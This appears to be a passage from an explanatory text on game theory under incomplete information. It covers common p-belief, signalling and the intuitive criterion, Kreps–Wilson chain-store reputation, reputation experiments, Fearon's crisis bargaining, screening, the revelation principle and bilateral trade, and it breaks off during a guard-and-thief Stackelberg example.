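The other way is to question what it means for beliefs to be close. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed *common p-belief* as an alternative to counting levels. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. This keeps all the levels of common knowledge but doesn't require certainty at any of them. When the payoffs are common p-belief with p close to 1, an equilibrium of the game with commonly known payoffs can survive almost unchanged if each player strictly prefers its action in that equilibrium.

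In the email game, good conditions never become common p-belief for any p above 1/2, however many messages arrive. A player 2 who receives no message thinks conditions are probably bad, a player 1 who receives no confirmation thinks player 2 probably received no message, and the same reasoning applies to each later confirmation. If only one message is sent, with a 0.001 chance of loss, good conditions are common 0.999-belief whenever it arrives. By this measure, the single message brings the players much closer to common knowledge than a thousand confirmations do, which matches how well they can coordinate in each case.

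In 2006, Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris measured the distance between types by how similarly they behave. By this measure, email types with many messages are not close to the type with common knowledge, because they act differently. Models with finitely many types can still approximate any hierarchy of beliefs, but only if they are not required to have a common prior. Some types without a common prior make bets that players with one would never make, so the common prior assumption affects behaviour even though it cannot be detected in the first hundred levels of belief.

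Types that are close by such a measure behave similarly, but an analyst may be unable to tell whether two types are close. Weinstein and Yildiz chose their measure because a researcher can observe only finitely many levels of belief, and because the players' own beliefs at the higher levels are probably only partly formed.

They accept that another standard suits cases where the types really are drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris studied such cases in 1997, counting two models as close only if they give similar probabilities to the payoffs before the draw. The email game fails this test because it starts with only an even chance that conditions are good. If that chance has to be close to 1, some nearby models still make not attacking the only reasonable action, but no nearby model makes attacking the only reasonable action.

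## What does a player's behaviour reveal about its type?

In most of the games so far, the players acted once and at the same time, so no player could learn from another's action. When one player moves first, the others can treat its move as evidence about its type. In the example that introduced Bayes' rule, B's price cut raised A's belief that B had low costs from 20% to two-thirds, because a low-cost firm was eight times as likely to cut its prices as a high-cost one. If both kinds of firm had been equally likely to cut prices, A would have learned nothing about B's costs.

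That example assumed how likely each type was to cut prices. In a game, these probabilities come from the players' plans. If high-cost firms know that rivals take a price cut as a sign of low costs, they have a reason to cut prices too. The more of them that do, the less a price cut reveals. An analyst therefore has to work out the plans and the inferences together.

Take the entry game, in which a strong monopolist prefers to fight an entrant and a weak one prefers to give way. Suppose entrants think that the monopolist is strong with probability 10%, and that a strong one always fights. What they should believe after a fight depends on how often a weak one fights:

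| Chance that a weak monopolist fights | Belief that the monopolist is strong, after a fight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 10% |

The middle figure is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3). In the first row, the types *separate*, meaning they act differently, so the action reveals the type. In the last row, they *pool*, meaning they act alike and reveal nothing. In the middle row, a fight makes it more likely that the monopolist is strong but doesn't prove it, while giving way would prove that it is weak.

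### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Bayesian Nash equilibrium is too permissive when players move in sequence, because it allows empty threats. Suppose both types of monopolist plan to fight entry, and the entrant stays out. Neither side can gain by changing its plan, since a weak monopolist never has to carry out its threat. But if the entrant did come in, a weak monopolist would do better to give way.

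Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring good choices everywhere in the game, including at points that the players do not expect to reach. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, defines a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* as a set of plans together with a set of beliefs, one for each point at which a player may have to act. It has two conditions:

- From every point onwards, each player's plan is a best response to the others' plans, given that player's beliefs.
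- The beliefs follow from the prior and the plans by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

Bayes' rule does not apply after an action that no type was supposed to take, because it would require dividing by the probability of that action, which is zero. The definition then allows any belief. Kreps and Wilson proposed a slightly stricter version, *sequential equilibrium*, in which the beliefs must also be the limit of those that would arise if players took every action with at least some tiny probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. Rasmusen considers this extra condition reasonable but more trouble than it is worth.

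### A signal that others will not copy

A job applicant who says "I am productive" gives an employer no evidence, because every applicant would say it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence showed how education could provide that evidence even if students learned nothing useful.

Suppose half of all workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2. Education of level y costs a low-productivity worker y and a high-productivity worker y/2, perhaps because the latter finds studying easier. Education does not change how much either produces. Employers see a worker's education but not their productivity, and competition forces employers to pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce.

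Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with education of at least y\*, and 1 to everyone else. A low-productivity worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y\* with it, so has no reason to study if y\* is at least 1. A high-productivity worker gets 2 − y\*/2 by studying, which is at least 1 if y\* is at most 2. The types therefore separate for any y\* between 1 and 2, and employers' beliefs about educated workers turn out to be correct.

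The signal works because it costs the two types different amounts. If education cost everyone y, both types would gain by studying when y\* was below 1, and neither would when it was above 1, so employers could never tell them apart. The LSE lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) give the general condition that the cost of the signal must be negatively correlated with productivity.

Signalling can also be wasteful. If y\* is 1.5, high-productivity workers keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and the others get 1. If employers ignored education, nobody would study and everyone would earn the average of 1.5. This pooling outcome is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

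### Beliefs after an unexpected action

The pooling equilibrium depends on what employers would believe about a worker who studied, although no worker does. Rasmusen shows how much such beliefs matter with a game about admission to a PhD programme. Of the possible applicants, 90% hate economics and 10% love it, and the university cannot tell which is which. Someone who does not apply gets 0, and a rejected applicant loses 1. If the university admits a hater, it and the student each lose 10, and if it admits a lover, they each gain 20.

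In one equilibrium, only lovers apply and the university admits them. In another, nobody applies, because the university would reject anyone who did. Rejection is the university's best response if it thinks an applicant is a hater with probability above 2/3. Since nobody applies in this equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not determine that probability, and one can argue for several answers:

- The application is a mistake, and both types are equally prone to mistakes. The university should keep its original belief of 90%, and reject the applicant.
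- Anyone foolish enough to apply when rejection is certain cannot have the good taste to love economics. The belief should be 100%, and again the university should reject.
- A hater would lose by applying whatever the university did, so the applicant must be a lover. The university should admit them, and the equilibrium collapses.

The third argument is the *intuitive criterion*, which Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. It concerns actions that nobody takes in a given equilibrium. If one type could only lose by taking such an action, however the other players interpreted it, while another type might gain, the other players should give the first type probability zero if they see it. The equilibrium fails if some type would then want to take the action.

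In Cho and Kreps's example, player A is "surly" with probability 90% and a "wimp" with probability 10%. A surly A prefers beer for breakfast and a wimp prefers quiche, and either type gets 1 for having the breakfast he prefers. Player B sees what A has and decides whether to fight him, which B would enjoy only if A is a wimp. A gets another 2 if B doesn't fight. In one equilibrium both types have quiche, because B would take a beer drinker for a wimp and fight him. A wimp already gets 3 in this equilibrium and would get at most 2 from beer, whereas a surly A gets 2 and could get 3. By the intuitive criterion, B should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly and leave him alone. A surly A would then switch to beer, so the equilibrium fails. The equilibrium in which both types drink beer survives, and in it B learns nothing about A's type from his breakfast.

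In Spence's game, the criterion leaves only the separating equilibrium with the least education, y\* = 1. Suppose y\* is 1.5 and a worker chooses 1.2 instead. A low-productivity worker would get at most 0.8 by doing this, less than the 1 available without education, so employers should conclude that the worker is highly productive and pay 2. A high-productivity worker would therefore get 1.4 instead of 1.25 by choosing 1.2. The criterion also rules out pooling without education, because only high-productivity workers would gain from choosing 0.6.

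This last result is hard to accept when low-productivity workers are rare. If they make up 1% of workers, pooling pays everyone 1.99. The criterion rejects that outcome because a high-productivity worker could gain slightly from education of 0.015 and a low-productivity worker could not. In the equilibrium that remains, high-productivity workers keep only 1.5 because they must distinguish themselves from this 1%. The reasoning behind the rejection is also questionable. If employers concluded that workers with education of 0.015 were productive, they should also conclude that workers without it were not, and pay them 1. Low-productivity workers would then want this education too, and it would no longer show who was productive.

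Other approaches try to determine what unexpected actions mean. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) lists three: assume that players see each other's signals imperfectly, so that no observation is impossible; assume that observing a signal is costly; or derive the beliefs from a model of how players learn. Rasmusen similarly suggests adding to the model a few students who love economics and enjoy writing applications. These students always apply, so the university can use Bayes' rule.

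### The chain-store paradox

When a player faces a series of opponents, each action can affect what later opponents believe about its type. The player's *reputation* is the probability that others assign to its being a certain type, given its past actions.

In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one local firm decides whether to open a competing shop. The firms decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. Kreps and Wilson's version uses the payoffs of the entry game. A firm that enters gets b if the store gives way and b − 1 if it fights, while the store loses 1 by fighting and nothing by giving way. The store earns a > 1 in each town where the firm stays out. Its total payoff is the sum over all towns.

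If everyone knows the store's payoffs, every firm enters and the store never fights. This is surprising because a is greater than 1, so the store would gain from a fight that kept even one later firm away. But in the last town the store has nobody left to discourage, so it will give way, and the last firm will enter whatever has happened before. A fight in the second-last town therefore cannot discourage anyone, so the store gives way there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

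Selten found this conclusion logically sound but implausible, and called it a paradox. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the store had fought every firm so far, the next one would remain certain that the store would give way. They trace this to the assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge, which leaves the firms with nothing to learn from the store's behaviour.

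### Kreps and Wilson's answer

Kreps and Wilson kept the game but made the entrants slightly unsure of the store's payoffs. The store is probably weak, with the payoffs above, but it may be strong and prefer to fight. Let p be the probability that the entrants currently assign to the store being strong.

A weak store gives way to the last firm, so the firm enters if p is below b, as in the game with one entrant.

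Suppose that p is below b when the store faces the second-last firm. If a weak store always fought this firm, a fight would reveal nothing, and the last firm would enter anyway. If a weak store never fought, a fight would prove that the store was strong, so a weak store could keep the last firm out by fighting once. In equilibrium, the weak store therefore randomises, fighting just often enough that a fight raises the belief that it is strong to exactly b. The last firm is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability 1/a. The store's expected gain from fighting is a × 1/a = 1, which equals the cost.

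The second-last firm needs to know how likely a fight is. A strong store always fights, and after a fight the probability that the store is strong is b, so the overall probability of a fight must be p/b. Entry pays if p/b is below b, or in other words if p is below b². Repeating the argument for the third-last firm gives b³. With n firms left, counting the one deciding, that firm enters if

p < bⁿ

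and stays out if p is above bⁿ.

The thresholds fall quickly as the number of remaining firms grows. Suppose b is 1/2 and the store is strong with probability 1/10. The thresholds for the last four firms, in the order in which they decide, are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Since 1/10 lies between 1/16 and 1/8, the first 17 of the 20 firms stay out, and the 18th, which is third from last, enters.

From there, play depends on chance:

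1. A weak store fights the third-last firm with probability 1/3. The overall probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so the firm gains 0.1 on average by entering.
2. If the store gives way, everyone knows that it is weak. The last two firms enter, and it gives way to both.
3. If the store fights, the belief that it is strong rises to 1/4, and the second-last firm is indifferent. If that firm stays out, the belief does not change and the last firm enters.
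4. If the second-last firm enters, a weak store again fights with probability 1/3. A second fight raises the belief to 1/2, which leaves the last firm indifferent.

A weak store earns 17a on average, compared with nothing when everyone knows its payoffs. No firm enters the first 17 towns, because even a weak store would fight there to avoid revealing itself while it still had so much to earn in later towns. The store therefore never has to fight in those 17 towns, and the firms learn nothing about it there and still think it is probably weak.

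A much smaller initial doubt can still deter entry. If the store is strong with probability 1/1,000, only the last nine firms might enter, whether there are 20 towns or 2,000.

This equilibrium also depends on beliefs after unexpected actions. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two entrants, in which the store is strong with probability 2/3. Both types of store give way to the first firm. If the store fought, the second firm would lower its probability that the store is strong to 1/4 and enter, so even a strong store prefers not to fight. Bayes' rule permits this belief because neither type was supposed to fight, but the belief makes little sense, since a strong store has more reason to fight than a weak one. Kreps and Wilson therefore required that a fight never make the store seem weaker. With that requirement, they proved that equilibrium behaviour is essentially unique.

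### What makes a reputation possible?

Milgrom and Roberts reached similar conclusions by assuming a different kind of uncertainty about the store. In their model, fighting is always less profitable for the store than sharing the market, but entrants think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting every entrant. A firm can then rationally sell at a loss to drive out a rival, because it gains in other markets. Many economists had argued that this would be irrational because the losses would exceed any later gains in the same market. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used to undercut new competitors early in the twentieth century, but note that it is hard to establish whether the companies meant to discourage later competitors.

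A reputation for fighting can deter entry even if every entrant knows that the store is weak, as long as this is not common knowledge. Each entrant may then expect the store to fight to deter others who might not know it is weak. Doubt about what others know can also change players' actions in the email game.

Protecting a reputation leads to greater losses when both sides have one to protect. Kreps and Wilson considered a single entrant that meets the store repeatedly and may be strong, meaning it gains from entering even if the store fights. A weak store and a weak entrant may then fight for some time, each hoping the other will give in first. The longer the fight lasts, the more each believes the other is strong. If each entrant plays only once, a weak one has little reason to pretend to be strong, because it has no later encounters in which to benefit.

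Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked where the strong type comes from. They assumed that a strong store is one that can bind itself to a plan at the start, and that other firms see the plan with a small chance of error. They proved that the chain-store paradox then returns in full, and every firm enters.

To see why, suppose the plan includes some fights, and consider the last of them. That fight cannot discourage any later firm, so it is worth planning only if it keeps out the firm in that town. But a weak store would copy the plan in all the earlier towns, so this firm would still think the store was probably weak and would enter, and the store would do better to leave the fight out. The same argument applies to whichever fight is then the last, so a store that can choose its plan never plans to fight. Firms disregard what they see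 of the plan because in equilibrium they already expect a particular plan and attribute any difference to error. The result assumes that the store cannot bind itself to a random plan, and it does not apply to a store that enjoys fighting.

Others may also learn about a player from sources besides its actions. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) adds a public signal of the store's type, such as a news report, after each entrant's turn. In this model, a longer series of entrants makes a reputation more valuable but also gives the entrants more chances to discover that the store is weak.

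If the cost of fighting is below a certain threshold, even a tiny initial doubt that the store is weak keeps the early entrants out, as long as enough others are still to come. Above the threshold, the first entrant comes in if it thinks the store is unlikely enough to be strong, however many others will follow. This is true even if the store values future profits as highly as present ones. The signals will eventually expose a weak store, so it can expect a fight to bring only a limited number of peaceful periods.

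In Kreps and Wilson's game, giving way once destroys a reputation. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, studied a lending game in which people sometimes act by mistake, as when a borrower's cheque is lost in the post. Suppose a reliable borrower misses a payment 5% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. If a lender is 90% sure that a borrower is reliable, one missed payment lowers the lender's confidence to 47%. If the lender starts at 50%, that confidence falls to 9%. Lenders can therefore give a borrower with a good record another chance.

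### Do people build reputations as predicted?

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a game about loans. One borrower faced eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. In one set of experiments, the payoffs were:

| | Lender | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| **No loan** | 10 | 10 |
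| **Loan repaid** | 40 | 60 |
| **Loan not repaid** | −100 | 150 |

The borrower also had a 33% chance of being a cooperative type, whose payoffs made repayment the better choice. The experimenters told the lenders this probability but not the borrower's type.

A lender should lend if the probability of repayment is at least 11/14, about 0.79. As in the chain-store game, the minimum belief a lender needs is this number raised to the power of the number of periods left: 0.79 with one period left, 0.62 with two, 0.38 with four and 0.30 with five. Starting from a belief of 0.33, ordinary borrowers should repay every loan in the first three periods and start to default some of the time in the fourth.

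Ordinary borrowers did repay early and default more often towards the end, but they started to default later, and defaulted less often, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt found that this behaviour made sense if lenders had brought to the laboratory a "homemade" belief that 17% of ordinary borrowers would cooperate even though their payoffs gave them no reason to. This raises the initial belief that a borrower will cooperate to 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.17 ≈ 0.44, and moves the first defaults from the fourth period to the fifth. The estimate was again close to 17% in experiments with a 10% chance of a cooperative borrower, and in others with no such borrowers.

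That agreement is impressive, but Schmidt points out that each estimate used only the first period in which many borrowers defaulted. When Schmidt fitted several models to all the data, including data from a later experiment, adjustments such as homemade beliefs helped explain the behaviour, but the size of the adjustment varied between experimental designs.

Neral and Ochs (1992) ran the later experiment, reported in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. They used a similar game with six periods and one lender throughout. They got much the same results with Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, then reduced what an ordinary borrower gained by defaulting.

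The theory predicts that, after this change, borrowers who randomise will repay as often as before and lenders will be less likely to lend again after a repayment, although one might expect both repayment and lending to rise. Borrowers must randomise so as to keep lenders indifferent, and the lenders' payoffs had not changed. Lenders must keep borrowers indifferent, and a borrower who is less tempted to default needs a smaller reward for repaying. If the payoff from default fell from 150 to 100, for example, the probability of a further loan after a repayment would have to fall from 64% to 44%. Neral and Ochs found that both predictions failed, and that people responded in the opposite direction. Homemade beliefs cannot explain this, because they alter when players start to randomise but not how they should respond to the change in payoffs.

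Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, ran a version of the chain-store game at Princeton. Each defender faced either four or eight entrants, and had a one-in-three chance of being a type that always did better by fighting. In theory, the first three of eight entrants should have stayed out, while with four entrants, about 36% should have entered in each period if the defender had not yet given way. More than 80% of the first entrants entered when there were four, and the rate was about as high with eight.

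The weak defenders also departed from the theory. Most gave way to the first entrant, even with eight to face, when in theory they should always have fought. Those who had not yet given way then fought for longer than the theory predicted, often until only one entrant remained. Some players wrote afterwards that giving way earned the most points, which was true only of the current period. Reputation still affected both sides. Entrants were much more likely to challenge a defender who had given way before, and weak defenders fought just 8% of the time when they faced only one entrant.

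*Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* used chain-store and buyer–seller experiments to compare a single opponent who plays every round with a series of opponents who each play once. The equilibrium in Kreps and Wilson's game is the same in either case, but in both types of experiment the player with a reputation to protect faced significantly more challenges from a long-run opponent. The study attributes this to the value of information. If a weak player randomised exactly as the theory requires, an opponent would gain nothing on average from what it learned by challenging. Real players are more predictable than that, so a challenge provides useful information for later rounds. A long-run opponent can use this information itself, but the information from a one-time opponent's challenge helps only later opponents.

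## How can you influence a player whose type you do not know?

In the chain-store game, a weak store kept rivals away because they did not know its type. Often, though, the player without the information is trying to influence the other. A government may want a neighbour to give up territory without a fight, or a seller may want each customer to pay as much as they are willing to. Both can usually make only one threat, offer or rule, and different types respond to it differently. If the government demands only what even the toughest opponent would accept, it gets less than most opponents would give up, but if it demands more, it risks a fight.

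### How much should a player demand?

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) models this trade-off for two states, A and B, that want the same territory. A demands a share x of it. B can accept and keep 1 − x, or fight, in which case the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

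Because fighting is costly, some divisions are always better for both sides than fighting. These give A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. In Fearon's illustration, two people can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with even chances of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

If A knew B's cost, it would demand exactly p + c_B, and B would just be willing to accept. Now suppose A doesn't know the cost. Let p be 0.5 and A's own cost 0.1, and let B's cost be spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. B refuses if 1 − x is less than 0.5 − c_B, which means if its cost is below x − 0.5. The probability of this is (x − 0.5)/0.4. A gets 0.4 from a war and x from an agreement, so for demands between 0.5 and 0.9 it expects

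(x − 0.5)/0.4 × 0.4 + (0.9 − x)/0.4 × x = 3.25x − 2.5x² − 0.5.

| A's demand | Chance that B fights | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |

The best demand is 0.65. If A demanded 0.01 more, it would gain that amount in the 62.5% of cases where B accepts, or 0.00625 on average. But the chance of war would rise by 2.5 percentage points, and A would lose the difference between 0.65 and 0.4 in each extra war, which is also 0.00625 on average. A therefore gains nothing by demanding more.

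A could have guaranteed peace by demanding 0.5, but it accepts a risk of war of more than one in three because most types of B will give up more than 0.5. Fearon proved that A's best demand carries some risk of war whenever A's own cost of fighting is low enough. In this example, A would make the safe demand only if its cost were at least 0.4. At a cost of zero, it would demand 0.7 and face a war half the time.

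If A knew B's cost, it would get 0.7 on average, about 0.144 more than it gets without knowing. Wars destroy 0.066 of this difference. The remaining 0.078 goes to B, because a B with a cost above 0.15 gets better terms than the minimum it would have accepted.

### Why not ask?

A truthful answer from B would prevent this kind of mistaken war, so Fearon let B make an announcement before A made its demand. If A planned to demand less from a B that said it was tough, every type of B would say so to get the smaller demand, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proved that, in any equilibrium where A does not randomise, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. He thought A would never randomise, but did not prove it.

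Talk was more useful in the arms race because some types cared mainly about matching their rival, so they had a reason to reveal what they would do. In Fearon's model, no type of B has such a reason. B could instead send a signal that a weaker type would be unwilling to copy, but the signals available in a crisis, such as mobilising troops, often create their own risk of war.

Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government could not accept military action against Serbia. German leaders gave such statements little weight, because they knew that Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, for his part, avoided asking directly what Britain would do, because the question would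 have shown how strongly Germany was backing Austria.

States may also hide their strength, because an enemy that knows their plans can prepare for them. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

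These cases fit the theory, but Fearon pointed out two limits. States always have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, so this alone cannot explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. Also, if private information about military strength were a major cause of wars, rational leaders would often lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when an opponent stood firm, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. Leaders commonly revise their beliefs about an opponent's willingness to fight, so the evidence is better for that part of the theory.

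### Offering a choice

A player who cannot find out another's type by asking may be able to offer a choice that different types will make differently. This is called *screening*. Suppose a company sells software that costs nothing to copy. Half of its customers are home users and half are businesses, and it can't tell which is which. They value its two versions as follows:

| | Home user | Business |
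|---|---|---|
| **Basic version** | 4 | 6 |
| **Full version** | 5 | 12 |

If the company could recognise each type, it would sell everyone the full version, at a price of 5 to home users and 12 to businesses, and earn 8.5 per customer on average. When it can't, businesses would simply claim to be home users. The company can instead sell the basic version to home users and the full version to businesses, but its prices have to meet two kinds of condition:

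- A *participation constraint* requires each type to do at least as well by buying as by walking away. Home users will therefore pay at most 4 for the basic version.
- An *incentive constraint* requires each type to do at least as well with the option meant for it as with the other. A business that bought the basic version for 4 would gain 2, so it must gain at least 2 from the full version, which can therefore cost at most 10.

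With prices of 4 and 10, the company earns 7 per customer. It would earn 6 by selling the full version only to businesses for 12, or 5 by selling it to everyone for 5.

The 2 that each business keeps is an *information rent*. The company has to let each business keep this much because the business could pose as a home user. Home users can't gain by posing as businesses, so they get no rent. They get an inferior product, even though the full version would cost the company nothing more and is worth 1 more to them. If the company sold them the full version for 5, businesses would buy it at that price too and would keep 7 instead of 2.

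The best menu also depends on how common the types are. If fewer than one customer in six is a business, the company should sell everyone the full version for 5. If more than two in three are businesses, it should stop serving home users, because serving them means leaving businesses more rent than home users bring in.

Some customers may go without something they value at more than it costs to supply. Manea and Maskin (2020) give an example in which a buyer is equally likely to have a high or a low value for an object that is worth nothing to the seller. If the values are 7 and 3, the seller does best by charging 7 and selling half the time, for an average total benefit of 3.5. If the high value drops to 5, the seller does better by charging 3 and always selling, and the average total benefit rises to 4 even though one type now values the object less.

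In the territorial dispute, A cannot do better than the single demand of 0.65 by offering B a menu, such as a choice between a harsh division for certain and a more generous one with some chance of war. To keep the peace with one more type of B, A would have to improve the terms for every type with a higher cost, since those types could imitate that one. Whatever form the offers take, A gains from keeping the peace with another type only if that type's cost is above 0.15.

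### The revelation principle

There are endless ways to bargain, with auctions, mediators or many rounds of offers, but a proof that no menu does better needs to consider only one kind. In a *direct mechanism*, each player privately reports a type to a referee, who then applies a rule announced in advance. The mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The *revelation principle* is that, for any equilibrium of any game, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism gives the same results.

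Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain why a referee can reproduce any equilibrium of any game without giving players a reason to lie about their types. The referee asks each player for a type, works out what that type would have done in the equilibrium, and carries out the result. If a player could gain by reporting a false type, that player could also have gained in the original game by acting as the false type would have, so the original plans would not have been an equilibrium.

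Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, work through an example with two countries, each of which may have a high or a low cost of war. Country 1 can challenge country 2, which can give in or resist. If country 2 resists, country 1 either backs down or fights. With suitable costs, there is an equilibrium in which country 1 always challenges, country 2 resists only if its cost is low, and country 1 then fights only if its own cost is low. The referee's rule is therefore:

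| | Country 2 reports a low cost | Country 2 reports a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 reports a low cost** | War | Country 2 gives in |
| **Country 1 reports a high cost** | Country 1 backs down | Country 2 gives in |

Suppose country 1 gets 1 if country 2 gives in and 0 if it backs down, the two types are equally likely, and a war is worth 0.4 to a low-cost country 1. An honest report gives this type an average of 0.7, while reporting a high cost would give it 0.5. A high-cost country 1, for which war is much worse than backing down, also does best by reporting honestly.

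According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several researchers independently extended it to Bayesian Nash equilibrium over the following years. The principle is especially useful for proving that a result is impossible, because if no incentive-compatible direct mechanism achieves it, no other procedure can. In the software example, an analyst can show that the company can't earn more than 7 by comparing only direct mechanisms.

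Real bargainers may not be able to run a direct mechanism. According to course notes from Ohio State University, the referee must keep to the announced rule even after learning everyone's type. A software company that learned a customer was a business would want to raise its price to 12, and a customer who expected this would not answer honestly.

### How well can two strangers trade?

So far, only one player's type has been unknown. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied trade between a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for the object. They assumed that the two values are independent, that either person can refuse to take part, and that nobody else contributes money. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure can make the object change hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

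Each trader has a reason to misstate their value to get a better price. A referee could get honest reports by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Then neither trader's report would affect their own price, only whether they traded. But if the buyer's value were 0.8 and the seller's 0.5, the buyer would pay 0.5 and the seller would receive 0.8. Someone else would have to supply the missing 0.3, which is the whole gain from the trade. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller average subsidy is enough.

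Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a way of trading without a subsidy. The buyer and seller name their prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12.

To check the buyer's side, note that the seller's price is then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. An offer of b in this range succeeds with a probability proportional to b − 1/4, and when it does, the average price is 3b/4 + 1/16. The buyer therefore wants to maximise

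(b − 1/4) × (v − 3b/4 − 1/16),

and the best offer is b = 2v/3 + 1/12, as the equilibrium requires. (A buyer who values the object at less than 1/4 can't trade profitably at any price the seller might ask.) The seller's side works in the same way.

The two trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they miss a gain of 0.2. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders still realise 84% of the possible gains (9/64 out of 1/6).

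Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under their assumptions, no procedure does better in this case. But the same game has other equilibria, and *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) reports that they realise anywhere from none of the gains to the same 84%.

The loss is often smaller or absent when one of the assumptions doesn't hold:

- **Separate values.** If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.
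- **Shared ownership.** Suppose each person owns half of the object, and whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that value. The Ohio State notes show that, with evenly spread values, both report honestly and the right person always gets the object. Neither knows in advance whether they will be buying or selling, so the temptation to exaggerate balances the temptation to understate.
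- **Less information.** Schottmüller considers traders who do not know even their own values exactly. Suppose the buyer learns only whether her value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether his is below 2/3. If both are, they trade at a price of 1/2. Some of these trades are mistakes, but the traders realise 89% of the possible gains because they have fewer ways to misrepresent themselves. The best arrangement that Schottmüller found numerically realises 97.5%.

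The loss also depends on the traders' values. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that traders lose at most half of the possible gains to private information if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

### Does private information make war unavoidable?

Unlike a buyer and a seller, who may be unsure whether they can gain by trading, Fearon's two states both know that some agreement is better than fighting. Fey and Ramsay showed that this knowledge can make a peaceful outcome possible. They used the revelation principle to study every way of bargaining in which either side can reject an agreement and fight.

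If only the costs of war are private, an arbitrator can always keep the peace by proposing to divide the territory according to each side's chance of winning. Both sides accept because fighting would give them the same share on average, minus the cost. In the example, A and B would get half each. A would rather make its own demand, which risks war but raises its average payoff from 0.5 to 0.556.

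Fey and Ramsay also found that a bargaining procedure that guarantees peace can't give a tougher type, one more willing to fight, a better expected result than a weaker type. Under such a procedure, no type would ever incur its cost of war, so a type that expected worse terms could imitate one that expected better terms.

Peace is harder to guarantee when countries are unsure of each other's strength. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Evenly matched sides each win a war half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, so a strong country expects to win with probability 0.65. To guarantee peace, a way of bargaining must offer a country the same terms on average whether it is strong or weak, and a strong country will refuse anything less than 0.65 minus its cost of war. Two strong countries would together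 require 1.3 minus their combined costs, but there is only 1 to divide. Unless those costs add up to at least 0.3, every way of bargaining carries some risk of war. An outside country could remove this risk by adding enough to what the two sides have to divide.

### Committing to a rule

A player may also influence others by making a *commitment*, which is a strategy it fixes and makes known before they act. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy, which may be mixed, and a follower then chooses a best response. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the leader doesn't know the follower's type.

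Suppose a guard can watch only one of two warehouses each night, North or South. A thief knows the probability x that the guard is at North, but not where the guard is tonight. A "northern" thief gains 3 by robbing North and 1 by robbing South, and a "southern" thief gains 1 from North and 3 from South. A thief who robs the guarded warehouse gains nothing. The owner thinks the thief is northern with probability 60%, and loses 1 if a robbery succeeds.

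A northern thief expects 3(1 − x) from North and x from South, and so goes to North if x is below 3/4. A southern thief goes to South if x is above 1/4. When x is between these two values, each thief goes to the warehouse they prefer, and the owner expects to lose

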